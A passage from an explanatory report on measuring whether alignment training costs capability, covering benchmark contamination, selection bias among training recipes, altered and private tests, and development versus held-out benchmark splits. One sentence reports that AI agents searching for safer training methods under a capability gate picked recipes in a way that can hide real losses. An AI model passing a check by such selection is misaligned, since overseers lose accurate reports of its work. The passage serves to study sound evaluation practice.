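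The drops in repair scores are more surprising, because the checkpoints had been trained to fix bugs. OpenHands LM and SWE-agent-LM-7B sometimes failed to follow the instructions, so their largest drops may be partly due to formatting errors. The others mostly kept to the format, but all seven had been trained to work as agents, and the Django tasks allowed only a single written answer. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect a change in how the models work rather than a lost skill.

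Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on each Django task separately. All six fine-tuned models improved on the task they were trained on, but their scores on the other tests fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on completion gained 14.5 points on completion and lost 22.8 on repair. A suite with completion as its only coding test would have recorded the gain but not the loss on repair.

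The same could happen with alignment training if developers mix in old training data to prevent forgetting and that data resembles the capability suite. According to the paper, though, benchmarks still separate models of clearly different strength, and a single score is useful for quick checks during development.

### Choosing the recipe that passes

Selection can hide a loss even when the benchmark is new and suitably difficult. Suppose a developer tries 20 training recipes, each of which lowers the model's true score by 6 points. The developer measures each loss with a standard error of 3 points and accepts a recipe if its measured loss is at most 3 points. Each recipe has a 16% chance of passing by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 97%. The smallest of the 20 measured losses will be 0.4 points on average.

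The effect would be weaker in practice because recipes tested on the same items and against the same baseline share some of their error. Recipes also differ in quality, so the best score partly reflects a better recipe. If the true losses average 6 points with a standard deviation of 2, the best-scoring of 20 recipes will appear to gain 0.7 points on average but will actually lose 3.9. Retesting the chosen recipe on new items removes the bias, because the chance error that favored it on the original items does not carry over.

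The AI agents that searched for safer training methods under a capability gate selected recipes in this way. Companies also do this when they choose which results to publish. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) cites evidence that some companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and disclosed only the best. Lambert estimates that large AI developers tune their models on about 50 evaluations, and notes that none disclose which public benchmarks they kept out of tuning.

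### New problems and private tests

Developers can try to remove test items from the training data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, sampled about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and dropped any training example that contained at least half of them. For AIME, HMMT and GPQA Diamond, it checked every eight-word phrase, then used a second model to find similar training examples and manually reviewed the closest matches. The paper acknowledges that some leaks could remain. A developer who starts from another company's model also can't filter the data that company used.

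Altered problems help detect the remaining leaks. New arithmetic problems are easy to generate with a program, but they test a narrow skill. Altering a coding task takes more work because it also needs a new solution and new tests. Altered problems may also be harder than the originals. On HellaSwag, paraphrasing alone lowered the scores of clean models by about 21 points.

To measure retention, evaluators can account for differences in difficulty by testing the model before and after alignment training on both the original and altered problems. If its score falls by 1 point on the original problems and 8 on the altered ones, memorised answers or practice on the familiar items may be hiding most of the loss. If the two sets are independent and equally large, the standard error of that seven-point gap is about 1.4 times that of either change, so evaluators need twice as many items in each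 set to measure the gap as precisely as either change.

Private tests give stronger protection. OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks that are never made public, but calls this resource-intensive. Outsiders can't audit such tasks, so a set with as many faults as SWE-Bench Pro could stay in use for longer. *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses fewer resources by having experts write new task descriptions for existing public code. It reports that successful solutions differed substantially from the official ones, which is evidence against word-for-word recall. *LLM Olympiad* proposes a sealed exam. Developers would submit a fixed model before anyone outside the organising team saw the tasks, and the organisers would publish everything afterwards. Each exam would work only once, so a developer could not use it to check every training step.

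### Development and held-out benchmarks

Another remedy is to divide a suite into development benchmarks, which guide decisions during training, and held-out benchmarks, which the developer runs only at the end. *Tulu 3* (2024), for example, paired benchmarks that test the same skill, such as MATH for development and DeepMind Mathematics as the held-out test. It then checked whether choices that looked good in development also helped on the held-out tests.

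Adding mathematics data to the SFT mix raised the 8-billion-parameter model's MATH score by 8.0 points and its DeepMind Mathematics score by 9.0, so the gain carried over fully. Adding synthetic "persona" examples raised IFEval from 53.6% to 72.8%, but the score on IFEval-OOD, which has the same structure with different instructions, went from 18.0% to 17.6%. The model had learned the kinds of instruction in IFEval without getting better at following new ones. Many retention studies use IFEval, and a model trained on its kinds of instruction could keep a high score while becoming worse at following others.

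In the same experiment, the average with safety examples in the training data was 64.1% on the development benchmarks and 29.9% on the held-out ones, compared with 63.7% and 29.7% without them. Neither set of benchmarks showed an alignment tax, and differences this small could easily be noise.

Later projects at the same institute kept the split between development and held-out benchmarks. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) ran its held-out benchmarks only after the model's release and found that most of the development gains carried over to them. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a 43-task suite to guide pretraining and held out four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics, BBH and LBPP, a coding test. BBH had been a development benchmark for Tülu 3, so it was not entirely new to the institute.

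A split between development and held-out benchmarks protects against selection but not contamination, since a public held-out benchmark may still be in the pretraining data. Comparisons between companies can also be unfair if one developer's held-out test guided another's training. If a model fails the held-out tests and the team changes the recipe and tries again, those tests have become part of development, and the team needs new ones. Held-out tests can also be expensive to run. Lambert puts the cost of one thorough run of a modern agent suite at more than $100,000.
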